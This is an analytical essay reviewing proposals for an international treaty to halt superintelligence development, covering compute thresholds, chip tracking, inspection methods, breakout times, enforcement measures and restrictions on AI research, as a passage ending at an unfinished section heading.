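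Three days later, Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, proposed a computing threshold. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, now MIRI.) His rule covered any machine that learns and can do at least N mathematical operations per second. N had to be high enough to spare applications such as weather forecasting and low enough to exclude anything significantly smarter than a person. He guessed 10^15. The only initial goal a covered machine could have was human happiness, which it would recognise in people's faces, voices and body language. The enforcement plan doesn't depend on that goal, which is open to MIRI's objection about happy people in jars.

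In the strict version of the plan, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be allowed to build learning machines above the limit. Its huge resources would also draw good designers away from outlaw projects. Chips were widespread but made in far fewer places, so the government could make manufacturers put a detector in every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. A chip would stop if it detected that it was in a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The most powerful chips would go only to certified centres. Police would recruit informers, since many people would probably know about such an ambitious project and outlaws tend to quarrel. Treaties would create inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully.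 A looser version would license private projects, with inspectors on their design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

Most of the methods Hibbard listed reappear in the draft treaties of the 2020s, but his computing limit is out of date. A single H100 chip does 989 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the limit he proposed for a whole machine. He also thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for a chip in somebody's home. MIRI puts most consumer PC hardware at between a third and a tenth of an H100, which is at least a hundred times his figure.

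He expected surprises, such as a project reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2s. He wrote that no regulation could cover every contingency, so the strategy would have to adapt.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky was still sceptical years later, when he spoke to the science journalist John Horgan for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that if he could issue decrees, he might put researchers on an island, pay them as well as top hedge funds do, and let them work on AI without publishing anything that would speed up everyone else. But he didn't see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

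People who discussed MIRI's work online often also argued that it is easier to get a tiny fraction of the planet to do something complicated than to get 99.9% of it to do something simple, especially if 99.9% isn't enough. One reply was that a ban might need only the policymakers of a few countries, such as the United States and China.

By 2025 Yudkowsky agreed with that reply. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft sets the same limits on training and on unmonitored clusters as the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Its writers acknowledge in the notes that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

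This shift partly reflects a change in the facts. In 2003 nobody knew what kind of machine an advanced AI would need, so a regulator had nothing definite to look for. The leading systems turned out to need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make and a regulator can count. His worry that computers are everywhere would still apply if researchers learned to build such systems with far less hardware, so the new treaties also restrict research.

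### Who would be in charge

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), left most of the enforcement details to be worked out later. It proposed that states ban all systems above 10^24 FLOP, civilian or military, and regulate those above 10^21. States would report their own large stocks of hardware, rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run, and meet every year in Geneva to review the limits. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith about an agency to verify compliance.

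Miotti's ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. The MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing models. Miotti expected the limit to fall as methods improved, but a later proposal by Miotti and colleagues raised it a thousandfold, to 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight enforcement plans.

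The three drafts differ most in who decides:

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Yearly conference of members | 15-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | Council of the United States and China, which may add members |
| Largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites | No figure | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
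| Who approves a short-notice inspection | Left to negotiation | A majority of the council | The whole council, by consensus |

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge because those countries lead in AI and because a small council can act quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and no others did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in almost every other country by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions.

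The consensus rule has an awkward result. A "challenge inspection" is a visit to a suspected site, which the host has to open within 24 hours. If the council must be unanimous and has two members, China can veto an inspection in China and the United States can veto one in the United States. These are the two countries that most need to check on each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the agreement, works the other way round: the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. (Even so, in the convention's first 25 years no member ever asked for one.)

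A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would also keep monitoring through their own intelligence services. The agreement requires its inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, to share everything it learns with both. Still, the majority vote in the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website seems a better rule than a veto.

### Finding the chips

To enforce limits on training, governments would need to know where the chips are. Members of the coalition would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) and move it to a site declared to the inspectorate. They would register the type, number and location of the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

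Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Large data centres would stay in place and be open to inspectors. Small clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Governments would find the chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, electricity data, satellite pictures, interviews with technicians and offers to buy unwanted hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but that the large data centres it had catalogued held only 15% of the total. They think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Governments should be able to find more than Epoch AI did because they can use subpoenas and spies. They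 would also have to deal with an existing black market, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

The agreement's 120-day deadline for registering clusters looks optimistic. Under the timeline in an appendix, governments would register the largest clusters on the first day and clusters of about a hundred H100s by day 100, but they would not register clusters of 16 H100s until the second year. On that timeline, even members acting in good faith would miss the deadline for the smallest clusters the agreement covers.

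New chips are much easier to track than old ones because only a few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three firms make nearly all the high-speed memory. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry makes production slightly less concentrated, but building an advanced chip factory in secret would still be close to impossible.

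Taiwan complicates enforcement because the factories are there and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspection as a workable precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets the IAEA inspect its reactors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

Members could normally sell chips to each other. They would need the council's agreement to sell chip-making machines, because a chip is out of date in a few years while a factory can keep producing for many. They could not sell either to non-members. The council could also cap the world's yearly chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

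### How long would a violator need?

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in relation to breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the rules would need to build what they forbid. At their full rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the agreement starts to require approval, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 50% utilisation, or half of top speed, and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the 16 chips do 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, and the times rise to about 18 days and five years.

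Larger clusters are another matter. The table uses the same 40% and adds the time to reach 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre and Miotti's later proposal would draw the line:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so it is unclear which column of the table applies. If it takes closer to 10^27 operations, a secret project would need either an enormous site or most of a decade, and other countries would have a fair chance of noticing it. If 10^24 is enough, they might have only days to notice. Every figure in the table also shrinks as methods improve.

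The bottom row shows the more worrying case, in which a government breaks the agreement openly. The agreement lets companies keep data centres with 100,000 chips or more, provided that inspectors are inside. A government that threw the inspectors out could pass the legal limit within hours. Everyone would know, but they would have very little time to respond.

Scher and colleagues accept this in order to keep today's AI services. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to leave the chips in place because fewer people would support a treaty that switched off everyone's existing AI, and because they are optimistic about inspection. That choice is defensible, but it relies heavily on the inspectors.

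### What inspectors could check

The fullest account of the inspectors' task is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They break it down into four claims that a country has to prove:

1. Its declared models and their outputs came from the work it declared.
2. Those models, with their data and code, have the properties that the rules require.
3. It has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres.
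4. It has no hidden data centres.

A government that intends to cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest to fake, so an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of illegal runs in known centres but only 40% of those in hidden ones, the government will use a hidden one. Its chance of being caught is then 40%, and raising the detection rate in known centres to 99% would not change that.

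The tools for the job are at very different stages:

| Tool | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | In use, but hard for third parties to check |
| Locating chips by signal delay | New |
| Sensors and network taps fitted to existing chips | Need development |
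| Security features inside chips | Simple versions are common; versions that could withstand a state need years of work |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that periodic visits can't provide continuous monitoring. Technical tools would fill that gap. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every problem they identified with these tools, but they expect that a determined state could defeat the versions inside and around the chips until much more research is done. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after it appeared. Until those mechanisms are ready, they would station people in the data centres.

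Signal delay is the simplest of the technical methods. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the method as novel but not invasive, and suggests that tools built to enforce export rules could later serve an international treaty.

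Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. To make that checkable, the owner could declare each job in advance and keep records as it runs. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen segments on a machine that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They would also estimate from the site's power use how much computing it could have done, and check that the declared jobs account for all of it.

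Inspectors would have to tally a data centre's computation accurately to detect a banned run. A centre with 10,000 H100s does about 10^25 operations in a month at 40% utilisation, so a banned run of 10^24 operations would be a tenth of its monthly work. In a centre ten times larger, the same run would be 1%, so the inspectors' margin of error would have to be smaller than 1%.

A cruder method limits what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does. Inspectors could require slow cables between the chips, so that a company could run models for its customers but not train new ones. Where no method gives enough assurance, the agreement requires the owner to switch the chips off.

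Enforcement is easier if inspectors only have to look for training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. AI models have since taken on a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would probably also have to monitor what people use existing models for. That is harder, and Scher and colleagues expected it to get harder the longer governments waited.

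Countries will also worry that inspectors could leave with military secrets, customers' data or models worth billions. One recent line of research tries to keep inspectors out of the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, as raw evidence that investigators can compare with the owner's declarations. The method doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which is an advantage between rivals, but it cannot help with hidden sites.

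### The hidden sites

Every plan is weakest at finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals are much more useful for watching known chips than for finding unknown ones. Large sites are mostly easy to find, but the chances of detection drop sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and other countries can't completely rule out a bigger site if a state is determined to hide it. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public data, so intelligence agencies may well be able to do better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise states that checks on how chips are used are only as good as the share of the world's chips that they cover.

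The agreement's limit of 16 chips is therefore far below anything outsiders could reliably detect. Baker and colleagues designed their methods only for projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because checking small projects would mean intruding on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues know that the limit will be hard to enforce, and rely on police work inside each country to apply it.

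Domestic enforcement would probably work against companies and private groups in countries whose governments want the ban to succeed. It would do much less against a government that was cheating, because that government would control the police. Exposing the cheating would then depend on foreign intelligence and on insiders who decide to talk. The agreement promises these insiders and their families asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Some may have a strong motive to come forward, since a secret superintelligence would endanger the people building it too.

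### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have managed

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 weapons production sites and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Under the START I treaty, Americans and Russians visited each other's missile sites hundreds of times in the first few years. The United States keeps two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant.

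The scale would be similar for the largest AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. An agency the size of the IAEA could plausibly monitor the first group but not the second.

In other ways nuclear inspectors have the easier job. They know how much material matters, because the IAEA works with a fixed figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb, whereas the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls as algorithms improve. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a swab long after the work has stopped. A chip carries no such trace of an illegal training run, and the resulting model is a file, which is easy to copy and hide.

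AI inspectors would also need much closer access than missile inspectors did. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could stand at the gate of a former missile factory and weigh or x-ray the vehicles coming out, without going inside. AI inspectors at the gate of a data centre would learn little more than how much electricity it uses.

The 1963 nuclear test ban is perhaps the most useful precedent. It prohibited tests in the air, under water and in space but left underground tests for later, because nobody could reliably detect them. An AI treaty on the same principle would start with the largest data centres and extend to smaller ones as inspection improved. Scher and colleagues consider such a staged start but point out that it would give states more time to hide chips.

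The nuclear record also includes failures. The NPT has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in half a century is a good result for a treaty meant to slow the spread of a weapon, but it would be a disaster for a ban on superintelligence if the first superintelligence could kill everyone.

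### From questions to air strikes

If inspectors or spies find a possible violation, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a request for an explanation and five days to provide one, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The next steps are trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

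As a last resort, the agreement allows any member to take "Protective Actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or a military attack on the facilities. The member must have credible evidence and act proportionately. It must also announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not occupy territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The same rules apply whether the target is a member or a state outside the coalition.

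Scher and colleagues argue that states would do this anyway if they understood the danger, and that stating the threat explicitly makes it more believable and harder to abuse. The point about believability is reasonable, because deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules.

The safeguards against abuse are weaker than they look. The council reviews each attack afterwards and acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. The legal basis is also doubtful. The agreement relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members can waive their own right to object, but not that of a country that never signed.

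Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as precedents. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Iran's nuclear programme met with sanctions, then the Stuxnet computer worm, then Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. Both countries were far weaker than those that attacked them. The same threat should work against most states that might try to build a superintelligence, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's leading AI companies.

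For those two countries, Scher and colleagues mention less violent options that they left out of the draft. Each could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could need a licence that several countries have to keep renewing, so a country that broke the rules would lose the use of its hardware. Or both could keep their largest clusters in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would give the other side a way to respond without bombing. The first two depend on locks that a government with physical possession of the chips couldn't remove, which engineers haven't built yet.

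## What would happen to ordinary machine learning research?

Limits on chips and training runs work only while building a dangerous AI takes a large training run. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing, so many advocates of a ban want to restrict some of that research too. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is necessary here. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need at least some research restrictions.

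### How fast the limits would wear out

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. An AI that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the most that their agreement would allow, would drop below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 when the requirement had fallen a hundredfold, which would take

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would take about two years to train that AI today and about a week after 4.2 years of progress.

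The inspectors could lower the limits as methods improved. But after 4.2 years, they would have to cut the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to 0.16, roughly an ordinary home computer, to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The level that matters is whatever a superintelligence would take, which nobody knows. The table shows how long it would take for an AI that needs 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP today to drop out of monitoring, at different rates of progress:

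| Yearly fall in computing needed | Needs 10^24 FLOP today | Needs 10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though one key quantity comes from only two families of models.

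Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training so far, and averages the trends using weights chosen by judgement.

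Several estimates fall close to the threefold figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is an illusion, because some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. A government planning a ban should probably allow for its limits to become ineffective anywhere from two to ten years after they take effect, because the estimate of 4.2 years is too precise.

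Progress also comes in sudden jumps, which an average hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The threefold average already includes that jump, but inspectors would have no warning of the next one. Another jump of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

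The remaining worry is that researchers might find an entirely different way of building AI that needs far fewer chips. People learn from much less data than today's models do, so more efficient methods are evidently possible. Limits designed around large clusters would do little to stop AI that could be built without them.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some recent evidence suggests that limits on computing would themselves slow improvement in methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They swapped parts of a small modern model for older versions and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. The changes they tested, plus others whose effects they took from the literature, explained less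 than a 100-fold gain.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network, was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, it was about 77-fold, and to those of 2023, 352-fold. (Estimates of this jump are oddly inconsistent. Scher and colleagues take their 7.2 from the same 2024 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite for a figure of 60.)

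Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new method that might double efficiency in a run of 10^15 FLOP but improve it a thousandfold in a run of 10^25. A researcher who could do only the small run would gain little from the method and might discard it. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow the improvement in algorithms. If companies can no longer train larger models each year, the part of the yearly gain that came from doing so should stop.

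This weakens the case for restricting research, though less than it first seems. The runs that Gundlach and colleagues call small are around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the point where MIRI's monitoring would begin, so an unmonitored run could be large enough to benefit from most of the known improvements. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, as Epoch AI points out.

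Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small-scale tests to compare model designs and training texts from 2019 with those from recent years. They write that, on a naive reading, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from collecting and filtering text more carefully. A law against new algorithms would miss that work unless it also covered data preparation, which many companies do for ordinary commercial reasons.

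### Half the innovations needed very few chips

Chip limits might stop only some of the research, even though researchers need chips to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used for the original paper's experiments on each of 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

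The transformer's inventors, for example, trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips from 2016, using about 4 × 10^19 operations. Sixteen H100s could do the same work in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so they needed almost no computation, though testing some of them required a lot of hardware.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the real totals, including failures and later tests at larger scale, would be higher. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully and look for different ideas. Among innovations that required substantial computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and chip limits might slow research more than they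 would have in the past.

Even so, the study makes it hard to rely on chip limits alone. The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight were enough for half of the innovations in the study. Lowering the limit to eight would not help much, because nobody has a reliable way to find clusters that small.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

The agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of research:

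- methods for training general-purpose AI that would make it significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods for spreading a training run over many sites, or otherwise evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Within these areas, an international office would class each activity as prohibited or controlled. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the office monitor it and see the results. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

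The draft doesn't go through individual projects, but its wording suggests how five of them would probably fare:

| Project | Probable status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts protein structures | Free | Its training method also improves language models |
| Driving software | Free | It grows into a general model of the physical world |
| A method that makes chatbots ten times cheaper to train | Prohibited | Very little |
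| An interpretability study of how a model reasons | Free or controlled | It shows how to make the model more capable |
| A coding agent | Free if it only packages an existing model | Its developer trains the model to reason better in general |

Even the free projects would need approval for a training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Three of the five could change status because of what the researchers discover. The transformer's inventors designed it for translation, which looks like a specific application, and tested it mainly on that. An official reading their proposal in 2017 would have had no obvious reason to stop them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by MIRI's Aaron Scher, who is also the draft agreement's first-named author, acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

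Goertzel and Pitt raised the same problem in 2012. They thought narrow and general AI were different in principle, but they knew of no rigorous test for distinguishing a narrow system from one well on the way to general intelligence. A workshop of about a dozen experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards general intelligence and reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt asked exactly how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it, and who would stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing the approved statistical formula with a better learning algorithm.

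The chatbot has since become the leading example of general-purpose AI, which supports their point. The MIRI draft avoids part of the difficulty by restricting methods of improving general AI instead of classifying every product. The hedge-fund programmer could use any existing learning algorithm. But a court would still have to decide when an improvement was "significant", and the office could change the definitions as the science changed, so a doctoral student might start a legal project and find it restricted two years later.

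Advocates reply that a ban would leave most of the useful work alone. Aguirre's site Keep The Future Human argues that developers could continue to build narrow systems, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and general systems up to human level. The MIRI draft is stricter and would stop research that made general-purpose models much better, even if they remained below human level. Researchers therefore can't assume that Aguirre's reassurance applies to every proposed ban.

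### Review boards, whitelists and secrets

Advance review of research is an old idea. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal to have AGI projects assessed by boards like those that oversee medical experiments on people. The boards' powers would range from supervising a project to banning it completely. They also cite the legal scholar Richard Posner's proposal for a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival.

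In Scher's version, organisations doing high-risk work would register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidents, since someone determined to cheat would not register. But it would also make it hard for anyone caught doing unregistered work to claim they had misunderstood the rules. Automated checks might make review much faster than it is in medicine.

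Review before publication would change computer science more. Researchers often work in public and share their code as they write it, and those in high-risk areas would have to stop doing so. That would hurt safety in one way, because fewer outsiders could find mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt, who build AI in the open, argue that a closed project rarely gets as much criticism as a public one. They also think secrecy is poor protection against misuse, since a member of the inner group can defect or a government can take over the project.

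The whitelist is more promising because it applies to large training runs and not to conversations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list. Someone who privately discovered a better method could not use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it. Developers could still use it on hidden chips, and the list would block harmless improvements until someone had reviewed them. But the whitelist would reduce the reward for secret research without requiring inspectors to find the researchers.

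The US government has restricted knowledge before, and Scher and colleagues collect several examples. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to classified documents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies order an inventor not to disclose or even use an invention, and they have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. The government also treated encryption software as a munition until 1996, which limited its export and private development.

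These laws show that a democracy can restrict research for decades, but they don't settle whether it could restrict AI research the same way. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. A rule on AI research would affect far more people than the rule on bomb design does, and somebody would almost certainly challenge it in court.

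Cryptography is probably the closest parallel to machine learning research, since both consist of mathematics and code that people can work on with ordinary computers. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium has reinforced nuclear secrecy, because someone who learns how a bomb works still can't easily build one. Scarce AI chips could have the same effect only for methods that need many of them.

Scientists have sometimes restricted themselves. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on especially dangerous experiments. But those biologists were worried about their own work. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a rule may fail if the people it covers think the danger is exaggerated and follow only the letter of the law. Advocates of a ban might therefore have to persuade much of the field as well as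 governments.

### How would anyone catch forbidden research?

A few researchers with a small cluster leave much less evidence than a large data centre does. Scher lists 28 ways to detect or prevent forbidden research, in four groups:

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of plans and papers |
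| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what models are used for |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping research-capable models and algorithms from spreading |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against secret projects. A treaty could copy the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher favours software that reads both code and records of AI use and reports only suspected violations, so that inspectors needn't see everything. Scher also favours checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods, as under the whitelist.

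Some of the remaining methods look much weaker. Polygraphs are unreliable, as Scher admits, and signed statements from employees would not stop a competent adversary. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Checks on declared chips would miss secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

The small number of experts would help inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and up to tens of millions know at least the basics. The agreement would have inspectors interview the leading researchers and track where they work. *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website also calls for tracking their whereabouts. Governments could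 also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

Many researchers object that no government can stop people from thinking, and that a ban would drive the work underground or abroad. Goertzel and Pitt feared that the first AGI might then come from a country with little interest in ethics, which would make a failed ban riskier than no ban. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, concedes that governments can't stop people from thinking. But it argues that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

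If that guess is right, about 70 of the 70,000 conference-goers would carry on, without salaries or large clusters, and so would 10,000 of the ten million people with basic knowledge. The police could probably manage 70 people but not 10,000, although few of the 10,000 could do anything important. The guess also covers only individuals, and a government that ran its own secret programme would protect its researchers from the police.

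Scher's more cautious, informal guess is that total research effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years would become 42. Progress probably wouldn't slow that much, because a smaller field would drop its least promising projects first. If the rate of progress fell with the square root of the effort, the limits would last about 13 years. Either way, an imperfect research ban could make the limits last a decade or more, provided that people do the research and that the threefold figure is about right.

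### Could safety research continue?

A ban that ends when researchers know how to make superintelligence safe must allow the research that would teach them. The MIRI draft doesn't list safety research among the restricted areas, and people could go on studying existing models. But safety research often makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, came largely from researchers who wanted AI to follow human wishes. It also helped turn language models into successful products, and Barnett's 2025 study mentions it as an example of algorithmic progress.

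Under the draft, a method like that could be restricted if it significantly improved general abilities. The office could class it as controlled, which would let researchers continue under supervision and seems the sensible choice. But an official who would be blamed for a disaster and get no credit for a discovery might still prohibit it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related difficulty with any plan to speed up safety work and slow down everything else, since nobody knows for certain which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down.

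The limits on training would affect safety research too. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, which researchers couldn't build to study. Advocates accept this because they think the models themselves are the danger. They would also point out that researchers still have much to learn from today's models, whose reasoning nobody fully understands. That is a good answer for the first years of a ban, but it gets weaker over time, because researchers would eventually have to show that their methods work on systems the law had never let them examine.

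Scher warns that badly designed restrictions could damage permitted research, and that governments could abuse some of the methods to suppress legitimate science. Even if nobody were prosecuted, a university might avoid a borderline project because its lawyers were nervous, and a student choosing a career might prefer a field without inspectors.

### When AI does the research

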